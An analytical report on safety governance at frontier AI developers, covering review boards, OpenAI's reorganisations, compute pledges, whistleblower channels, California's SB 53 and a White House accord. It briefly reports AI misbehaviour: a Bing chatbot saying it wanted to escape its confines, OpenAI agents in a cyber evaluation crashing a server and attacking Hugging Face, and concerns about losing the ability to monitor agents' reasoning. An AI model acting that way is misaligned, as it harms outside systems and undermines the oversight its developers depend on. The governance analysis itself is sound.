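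In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review frontier models. According to Microsoft, the two companies agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. One of the board's reviews covered GPT-4.

In 2022, however, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that Microsoft did this against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Thezvi's *OpenAI #16* points to a separate confirmation that someone at Microsoft had tested an early version of the model in India without approval.

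Fortune (2023) had reported signs of the test much earlier. In February 2023, the new Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him and wanted to escape its confines as a search engine. Users in India appeared to have used the same chatbot months before. Their experiences could have warned both companies, though nobody can know whether a board review would have found the problem.

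Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, described the episode at the Musk trial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model had not posed a huge risk, but the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

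Her point about precedent is a good one because people are most likely to skip a review when the model seems harmless. If nothing bad happens and nobody faces a consequence, the next team learns that the review is optional. Simons's boundary systems depend on consequences, and neither company is known to have penalised anyone for the test in India, so the review was close to voluntary in practice.

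The joint board also lacked physical control over releases. Microsoft ran Bing, so it could give users the model without the board's approval. A company could give its reviewing body this control by programming its servers not to offer a model to outsiders until the body has recorded its approval. An administrator could still override this lock, but the override would leave a record. The lock should depend on who can use the model, because otherwise a team could avoid it by calling its launch an internal experiment.

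### Two reorganisations at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under a research executive for the second time in less than two years. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff the teams would report to Mia (Amelia) Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over his role on an interim basis.

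In his memo, Mark Chen defended the change by saying that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He also argued that closer integration would give safety staff an earlier say in launch decisions, according to Jackson Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). News of the change came out on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, so it was not a response to the attack.

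The second reorganisation is in dispute. On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, reports that the company gave this work to senior staff in existing teams as part of "streamlining" before a planned public share sale. The Italian news agency Adnkronos reported in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* that Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI systems.

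OpenAI denied the report. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that nobody disputes that subjects such as biology and cybersecurity are assigned to separate senior people. The two accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin thought the important loss was that no single team now saw the whole picture. OpenAI could answer that Jain does, but she also runs the rest of safety systems, including ordinary safeguards and evaluations. A danger that crosses subjects, such as a model that improves its own hacking tools, might go unaddressed because two leaders each expect the other to deal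 with it.

In May, Kolter had told the court that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, in several groups including preparedness. The reorganisation did not obviously reduce that number, and Constantin reported that nobody appeared to have lost a job. But head count is a poor guide to influence, because 200 people whose leader can be overruled by a research executive may have less effect on a launch date than 20 who report to the board.

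### An earlier say, or a separate judgement?

The first argument for integration is timing. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had more influence when they joined a project at the design stage than when a team consulted them just before launch. Safety staff who work beside researchers can see early training results, hear informally about odd behaviour and suggest a change while it is still easy to make. Expertise in frontier models is also scarce, and a separate department may struggle to attract people who can follow the research.

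Grote and colleagues' principle also gives integration some support. A head of research controls how the company trains a model and which experiments it runs. If a different executive answers for safety, the head of research can take risks for which someone else will get the blame. Putting research and safety under Glaese makes the person who controls the work accountable for its dangers.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that a vice president of research and safety would favour research when the two conflict, because its results are easier to measure. The safety staff who report to her may also hesitate to press an objection that would make her miss a target. NASA's safety staff were in a similar position before the space shuttle Columbia was lost.

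Each side is right about a different step, because to stop a faulty model a reviewer has to notice the fault and then press the objection. Suppose an embedded reviewer notices 80% of serious faults and presses 60% of those, while a separate reviewer notices 50% and presses 90%. The embedded reviewer then challenges 48% of serious faults (0.8 × 0.6) and the separate one 45% (0.5 × 0.9). If a close deadline makes the embedded reviewer press only 40% of the faults noticed, the 48% drops to 32%.

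A company would do better with both reviewers than with either alone. If they worked independently, at least one would challenge about 71% of the faults when no deadline was close (1 − 0.52 × 0.55) and about 63% when one was. These numbers are invented, and the reviewers would probably miss some of the same faults, but the calculation suggests that a developer gains more from adding a second reporting line than from moving everyone from one structure to the other.

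OpenAI's record since July offers only limited evidence of how well its new structure works. Two months after the safety teams moved under research, the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over safety findings, and Jain explained the decision publicly. This shows that a safety team within research can take part in a decision to stop a release. But the attack on Hugging Face had already made OpenAI more cautious, so the case doesn't show how the structure would work without a recent incident.

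### NASA's independent technical authority

The board that investigated the loss of Columbia proposed taking certain decisions away from the shuttle programme's managers. An independent technical authority would set the technical standards and be the only body able to grant waivers from them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

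Each of these powers addresses a failure that preceded one of the accidents. Programme managers had waived the launch constraint on Challenger's booster joint, and before the Columbia accident they had classed foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Under the proposal, a manager who wanted to fly with a known fault would have needed the consent of someone who gained nothing from an early launch. At an AI developer, an equivalent authority would control the test limits, decide whether a strange result was a known issue, and approve any exception. Its budget would not come from the research or product divisions.

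NASA set up a technical authority under its chief engineer and later divided the role among engineering, safety and medical staff, with funding separate from the programmes. The arrangement had a public test in June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery's second flight after the accident, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned parts of the external tank's foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued, among other things, that waiting would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010.

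Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right about the risk. The episode does show some of what the new arrangement achieved. Unlike the objections to Challenger's launch, this one reached the head of NASA, who had to reject it openly, and everyone knew he had made the decision.

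The episode also shows that independence inside an organisation is limited. Scolese, O'Connor and the programme managers all answered to the same administrator, who cared about the schedule. An AI developer could instead make its technical authority report to a board committee, so that the chief executive could not overrule it alone. The committee would need enough expertise to judge a dispute that might arise two days before a launch.

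An independent authority can also weaken over time. In 2005, Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated NASA's new arrangement. In some runs the authority kept its influence, but in others its effectiveness collapsed and risk rose. The results depended on the modellers' assumptions about how people at NASA would behave, so they show a possible danger but not its likelihood. The same thing could plausibly happen at an AI developer if good engineers avoided the safety department because it doesn't launch products, and researchers then stopped taking its objections seriously.

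### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Banks and other large companies often combine embedded and separate review in an arrangement called the three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed a version for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The research and product teams manage the risks of their own work. Specialists in risk, compliance and safety advise those teams and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether everyone else's procedures work and report to the board rather than to management.

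Suppose a model is due for release and the policy requires ten hours of expert testing on the final version. The product team schedules the testing, and the safety team examines it and objects if the results look weak. An internal auditor samples past releases instead of retesting the model. She finds that in three of the eight she sampled, the experts had tested an earlier version, and she tells the board. Those three models are already with customers by then, so her work mainly protects later releases.

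In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett further argued that internal auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and offer staff someone to approach with concerns. He conceded that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on auditors' ability to spot poor practices. An auditor who does not understand how testers get the best performance out of a model may confirm that a test took place without noticing that it was too easy.

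Some evidence from other industries supports internal audit. Matthew Ege, an accounting researcher, found in a 2015 study that misconduct by managers was less likely at US companies with more competent and objective internal auditors. Well-run companies may hire better auditors, so the auditors may not have caused the difference. The misconduct also concerned matters such as financial reporting, for which auditors have established standards, but no comparable standards exist for judging whether a new model could help someone make a weapon.

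Many British banks had adopted the three lines before the 2008 financial crisis, with encouragement from regulators. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the arrangement had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that the arrangement had blurred responsibilities and that staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the revenue.

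The commission's criticism applies to a developer whose safety specialists depend on researchers' goodwill. A release gets very little review if the product team relies on the safety team to catch its mistakes, the safety team relies on the auditors, and the auditors look only at paperwork. A developer can reduce this danger by making one person responsible for each step and giving that person the means to do the job, as Grote and colleagues' principle requires. For example, the safety specialist responsible for a test's quality should be able to refuse to sign off on the result if managers cut the test short.

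Internal auditors would be most useful to the part-time directors on a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. A small audit staff could read the test records, attend reviews and tell the directors about a skipped step before management presented its own account. Unlike external auditors, they would work inside the company all year, but they would also depend on it for their salaries.

### Who can stop work that is already under way?

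When a fault appears suddenly, the authority to stop work has to belong to someone close to it, because a board committee cannot watch a training run around the clock. In Toyota's factories, any worker who sees a defect can pull a cord to call for help without first proving that the defect is serious. The line stops if nobody fixes the problem in time.

OpenAI had at least one chance to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, which drew on the company's technical report, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a cyber evaluation on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack began four days later.

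It is unclear whether the responders could have stopped the evaluation themselves or only advised others to do so. Either way, continuing was the default and someone had to justify a halt. A stop rule can reverse this by requiring work to pause when agents do something unexplained and resume once someone has explained it.

False alarms would waste time, but probably less than an incident would. If each unnecessary pause lasted two hours, 100 of them would take 200 hours. OpenAI's halt after the incident of 20 September lasted about eleven days, or 264 hours, and affected its most capable models. Pausing would save time even if only one pause in 100 prevented a halt of that length. This comparison assumes that each pause affects about as much work as the September halt did. A single evaluation usually involves much less work, so the comparison tends to overstate the time lost to pauses.

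Deciding who can restart a run needs as much care as deciding who can stop one. The people running an evaluation want their results and may think that patching a server has solved the problem, as OpenAI apparently did on 7 July. A developer could allow any engineer to stop a run but require a written explanation of the cause and approval from someone outside the team before it restarts. That person would need to be available at night and at weekends, because a team that has to wait until Monday to restart will be reluctant to stop on a Friday.

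## Do company values, resources and protection for dissent keep safety staff influential?

An engineer with the authority to stop a training run is less likely to use it if she thinks the company's stated values are insincere, or if the last colleague who objected lost his job. The safety team also needs enough people and computing power to find faults.

### What a mission statement can settle

OpenAI set out its values in a 2018 charter. It promised to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. Anthropic says its mission is to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. In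 Simons's terms, the charter and the mission statement are both belief systems.

Simons observed that managers write mission statements broadly so that everyone from clerks to executives can share them. He thought their purpose was to win commitment, which critics miss when they ridicule the statements, as they often do, for lacking substance. But a broad statement also lets both sides of a release dispute appeal to the same words. A product manager can argue that releasing a useful model now benefits humanity, and a tester can argue that two more weeks of work would benefit it more. Staff learn what the mission means by watching how senior managers settle such disputes, which is why Simons held that a belief system works only if managers' actions support it.

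OpenAI's promise to help a rival is a poor test of that condition, because the company has never announced that a rival's project met its terms. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff saw their leaders withdraw the company's pledge to pause training, and in August they saw them pause some of its riskiest training anyway.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, publicly agreed, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Hubinger evidently felt free to say so, but he is a well-known researcher, and junior staff might not feel as free. Being able to speak openly also doesn't give staff the power to delay a model.

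### The promise of 20%

OpenAI made a more testable commitment in July 2023, when it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to finding ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It announced a Superalignment team for this work, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Less than a year later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company had never delivered the promised computing power.

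About six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra computing power. OpenAI divided its computing power among teams every quarter, and a team that needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" capacity. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

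The promise was ambiguously worded. One source said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest at the end. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 300 a year later. Twenty units would then be about 7% of the new total, and five units less than 2%. An executive could therefore give the team a tiny share of the company's chips and still claim to be keeping the promise. The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That brief summary does not specify which total the percentage refers to.

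Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman (2024) reported that in the same posts, Leike told OpenAI's employees he was counting on them to change its culture. The company disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other work.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough standing to win arguments over chips. If they were right, the team's access to chips depended on Sutskever's relationship with Altman.

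Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match each new model. They emphasised testing the models under development more than theories about controlling future ones. A company may reasonably decide that a research programme is not worth a fifth of its chips, but OpenAI did not announce that it had changed its mind. In the summer of 2024 Altman wrote that the promised 20% covered safety efforts across the company, although OpenAI had made the promise when it launched the Superalignment team.

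Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented losing the competition for chips. OpenAI did not answer his questions. Leike's account is more credible because he gave it publicly under his own name, and it matches the anonymous sources' accounts on the main point.

Other safety staff left around the same time. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures of people known for their concerns about AI safety, though OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them for alleged leaks. Fortune (2024) reported that John Schulman, a co-founder, had also left by August 2024. Their reasons may have varied, but each departure removed someone who might have objected to a later launch.

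### How much computing power is enough?

In 2026, Kolter put OpenAI's safety staff at about 200, and the company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing a monitored model uses. These figures are a rough guide to its more recent safety effort. On the company's estimate, monitoring takes about 17% of the combined computing (20 out of 120). If OpenAI monitored all its work and counted the computing used for monitoring as safety work, it could nearly reach a company-wide target of 20% without devoting any computing to research on controlling future models.

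A developer's safety budget would be more informative if it separated monitoring, tests of models due for release, and longer-term research. Recording the requests that executives refused would also help, because a shortage matters most when a test cannot wait. If testers find something odd eight days before a launch and need ten times their usual computing power to investigate, they may have to ask an executive who wants the same chips for the next training run.

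A developer could instead give its head of safety a reserve of computing power to use without asking permission. Some chips would sit idle, although other teams could borrow them if they agreed to return them within hours. Executives might also come to treat the reserve as a limit on what the safety team should get. Even so, testers could start an urgent investigation without first having to argue for computing power.

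### Paying people for caution

Many OpenAI employees receive part of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that gains value when investors expect it to do well. If a tester has a stake worth $2 million and a delay lowers the company's value by 1%, the tester loses $20,000 on paper. Equity can also encourage caution, because a disaster would lower the company's value. But employees cannot lose more than their stake is worth, however much harm a model does to other people.

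Some companies link executives' bonuses to safety or security. In June 2024, after a series of break-ins by hackers, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US House committee that under a new rule, one-third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. The rule concerned the security of Microsoft's products and systems, not the dangers of AI models, but it shows that a large technology company can tie executives' pay to something other than growth.

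Such a bonus can fail to reflect a major accident, as it did at the drilling company Transocean. In April 2010 an explosion on its rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people. The company still paid executives a safety bonus and told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its statistical measures. One of these was the company-wide rate of recordable incidents, which a single disaster hardly changes. After a public outcry, the executives donated the money to the victims' families.

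Research on more easily measured goals is more encouraging. In a 2019 study of large US companies from 2004 to 2013, Caroline Flammer and colleagues found that firms polluted less after they began basing part of executives' pay on social and environmental criteria. The firms chose to adopt these criteria, so some may have been planning to cut pollution anyway.

The worst dangers of a frontier model are more like the rig explosion than pollution, because years may pass without a disaster. A developer could avoid rewarding executives for good luck by paying them for precautions, such as completing every planned test on the final version of a model. The executives would then have a reason to plan fewer tests, so somebody else would have to choose the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom's alternative was a fixed wage, which would mean no launch bonus.

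Promotions may influence staff more than bonuses do, because everyone can see who gets promoted. Simons noted that companies sometimes fire a manager for inflating an expense report by $50, to show that they take their limits seriously. Promoting someone whose objection had delayed a profitable launch would give a developer's staff better evidence of its values than a charter would.

### The price of criticism after leaving

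Until 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise the company. Kahn reported that its separation agreements let OpenAI take back equity that employees had already earned if they criticised the company or acknowledged that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign would also lose the equity. According to Transformer, Daniel Kokotajlo said he had given up his equity to stay free to speak.

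After the news site Vox revealed these terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. But a threat alone can keep people quiet, and outsiders cannot count the criticisms that former employees withheld. OpenAI removed the terms and told former employees it would not enforce them. Anthropic later conceded that some of its own agreements had been unclear and said it would not use them against people who raised safety concerns.

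In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff for taking concerns to federal regulators and made them give up their right to rewards for doing so, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

A month earlier, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published the "Right to Warn" letter, as TechRepublic reported. They asked AI companies not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from discussing risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against people who went public after exhausting other routes. OpenAI answered that staff could already raise concerns at Q&A sessions with the board, in leaders' office hours and on an anonymous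 hotline, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

Companies have been slowest to accept the request about employees going public. They have a legitimate concern that a sincerely mistaken employee could reveal how to get around a safeguard. The signatories replied that public warnings should come last. But trying other channels first takes time, and a launch may be only days away.

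### Internal channels

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, revised in January 2026, defines misconduct and AI safety concerns separately (OpenAI, 2026). Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy. A safety concern is any good-faith belief that a model could harm customers or society, and OpenAI's examples include gaps in launch processes and weak safeguards. Both employees and contractors can use the policy.

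OpenAI handles the two kinds of report differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and assign it to an investigator who has no conflict of interest. The employee should normally get an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team and subject experts check whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information. They can refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people have already considered it. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

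At OpenAI, a tester who thinks a manager deliberately broke the safety framework can get an investigation. If the tester instead thinks the company followed the framework and still made a dangerous decision, OpenAI checks who made the decision and what they knew. That check would have done little for the two employees who emailed top executives about weak monitoring in 2026, because the right people had already read the warning and answered it. OpenAI also does not promise to delay a release while it reviews a concern.

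In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) called OpenAI's new whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns, had reviewed the earlier version and found that the new one at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations. It also found that the policy gives employees no way to appeal, and that OpenAI had not shown how independent the compliance team is from executives. It warned that a promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable where the law does not already prohibit retaliation.

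Anthropic has a narrower public policy. It says its staff can use an emergency alert system, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025 it published the rules for the anonymous channel. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic also committed to monitoring how well the arrangement works, which AIWI called a first for a frontier developer.

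What staff can report through the channel depends on the policy it enforces. After Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training, staff could no longer report a failure to pause as a breach, though they could still raise the danger in the forum or with a manager.

Outsiders know less about other developers' whistleblowing policies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, xAI said it had a policy but had not published it, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs by January 2026, according to AIWI.

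### What California's law protects

California gave some of these channels legal force with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law, as published on FindLaw, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter.

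SB 53 puts much of the burden of proof on the company. An employee who has been dismissed, for example, has to show that retaliation for a protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can also order temporary relief before it decides the case.

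SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many people and many dangers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. It does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

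Any employee, covered or not, can report a violation of the law itself, and the law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. This may be the more useful protection near a launch. If a developer commits to a certain test in its framework and managers skip it, an employee can report that without proving that anyone would have died. A violation is much harder to show if the developer has committed only to "sufficient" safeguards.

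The required updates can also come too late. Someone who reports a danger three weeks before a launch might receive the first one after the model is on sale. The penalty for retaliation is low, at most $10,000 per violation, although an employee can sue for damages.

A bill before the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend protection to contractors and cover security weaknesses. It was still pending in early November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law would also require developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

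### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company is enforcing a confidentiality rule or retaliating. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026).

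Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers stated in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described and would not argue about the details in public, Financial Express reported.

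In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin argued that OpenAI's stated reasons for firing the three employees were probably a pretext, because it fired them at the same time but the reasons differed from person to person. This is suggestive but far from conclusive, since one investigation can find several kinds of misconduct, and Wiblin himself cited a later Wall Street Journal report that linked the dismissals to a leak inquiry.

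OpenAI has good reason to control confidential information. But staff can follow its rules only if they know what the rules are, and OpenAI has not explained publicly what the three researchers did wrong. Colleagues who work with outside evaluators may respond by sharing less than the company allows, for fear of breaking a rule by accident. A written list of what staff may tell an evaluator would reduce that risk, and OpenAI could publish one without discussing the three researchers.

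The case also shows a gap in SB 53. The law does not protect a conversation with METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. It could protect Korbak's internal warnings if they concerned a danger serious enough to meet the law's threshold.

Safety staff also have some protection because their skills are scarce. Wiblin argued that AI companies fear losing employees they need if those employees conclude that the company is doing wrong. OpenAI's employees showed the power this gives them in November 2023, when 95% of them signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. But they were backing the chief executive against directors who had tried to remove him, and a lone tester who objects to a launch cannot count on the same support.

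### When people speak up, and whether managers listen

Research in other industries suggests that many doubts never reach a manager. In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting and finance, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common fear was being seen as troublemakers. The sample is small, but most of them had jobs in which the boss needed their knowledge, as testers do.

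Managers' behaviour seems to affect whether employees speak up. In a 2007 study, James Detert and Ethan Burris surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to ideas, and the relationship was strongest among the best performers. The survey cannot prove that openness caused people to speak, since managers may seem more open to employees who already talk to them.

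In later research that included experiments, Burris found that managers rated employees who challenged existing plans as worse performers than those who made supportive suggestions. Managers were also less likely to endorse the challengers' ideas. A request to postpone a launch is a very direct challenge, which is one reason to make dissent part of somebody's job, as OpenAI does with dissent reports on training runs. Managers then have less reason to treat an objection as disloyalty.

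SEC figures suggest that reporting a problem inside a company carries more risk than going straight to the authorities, which is plausible because a company can punish only the people it knows about. According to AIWI, 75% of the people behind successful cases in 2021 had reported internally first, but such people accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If both figures described the same group, retaliation would be about six times as common among those who reported internally first ((0.95/0.75) ÷ (0.05/0.25)). They describe different groups, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

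In a study published in 2020, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million internal reports from US public companies that used hotlines run by NAVEX, the firm whose system Anthropic uses. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. The hotlines did not necessarily cause this, because well-managed companies may both encourage reporting and be sued less. But the result suggests that a low number of reports can be a bad sign. If a developer's staff file no safety concerns in the month before a launch, its executives should ask whether staff had none or did not trust the channel.

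## Can outside auditors, regulators and agreements between rivals hold internal controls in place?

Managers who create an internal control can usually waive it. Accountants call this management override and treat it as a limit on every internal control. When Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training, nobody outside the company could have stopped it.

A developer that keeps its controls may also fall behind a rival that doesn't. OpenAI wrote in its proposal of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, that its September halt had come "at a real competitive cost". It added that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

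Suppose two developers each have a model ready that may be unsafe. If both delay, each loses $1 billion in sales. If both release, each should expect to lose $2 billion, because an accident would damage the whole industry. If only one delays, it loses $4 billion as customers leave, and its rival gains $1 billion. Each developer is $2 billion better off releasing, whatever the other does. So both release, and each should expect to lose $1 billion more than if both had delayed.

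A penalty of more than $2 billion for releasing would change their choice if regulators were certain to catch them. If regulators caught only one breach in four, the penalty would have to exceed $8 billion. The strength of an outside check therefore depends on how much outsiders can see and how large the penalty is.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator will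 also check them. An independent committee of the board will receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The arrangement resembles the three lines of defence that banks use, with an outsider added. It requires the biggest changes at the companies that had the least internal oversight. OpenAI already had a board committee that could halt a release, whereas xAI is not known to have had any separate body with that power.

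The auditor checks only whether the controls operate "as intended". If a company intends to spend two days testing each model for cyber attack, and does so every time, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works, even if two days is far too short. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. They promised to meet regularly to work out standards.

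*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that signing was voluntary. A company that breaks its word faces no penalty under the accord. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". A public promise still puts some pressure on the companies, because journalists can ask each one to name its auditor and its committee. The signatories also acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later.

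A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so it could benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. Her question is still a good one, and the United States had to answer it for financial auditors a generation ago.

### Evaluators inside the company

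In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company while it develops its models. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The main advantage over an annual audit is that an evaluator who is present during training can object months before a launch. The evaluator can also see tests that the company started and then abandoned.

Apollo Research's four-month project at OpenAI is the clearest known step since then. Anthropic kept its promise in the documents for its stock-market listing, according to the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have given an embedded evaluator the power to delay a release.

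Evaluators also need the developer's staff to talk to them, and the dismissals at OpenAI in October may have made that less likely. A developer can end an embedded evaluator's access, which gives the evaluator a reason to soften criticism. A fixed term that the company cannot shorten would help, as would outside funding. The most useful right would be to publish a conclusion without the company's approval, leaving out only details that could help an attacker. The evaluator could then make a breach damaging to the company, even without the power to stop the release.

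### Legal duties around a release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks, including how far outside evaluators took part. The law counts a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless their access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. A company would therefore find it hard to postpone the report by calling a public release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

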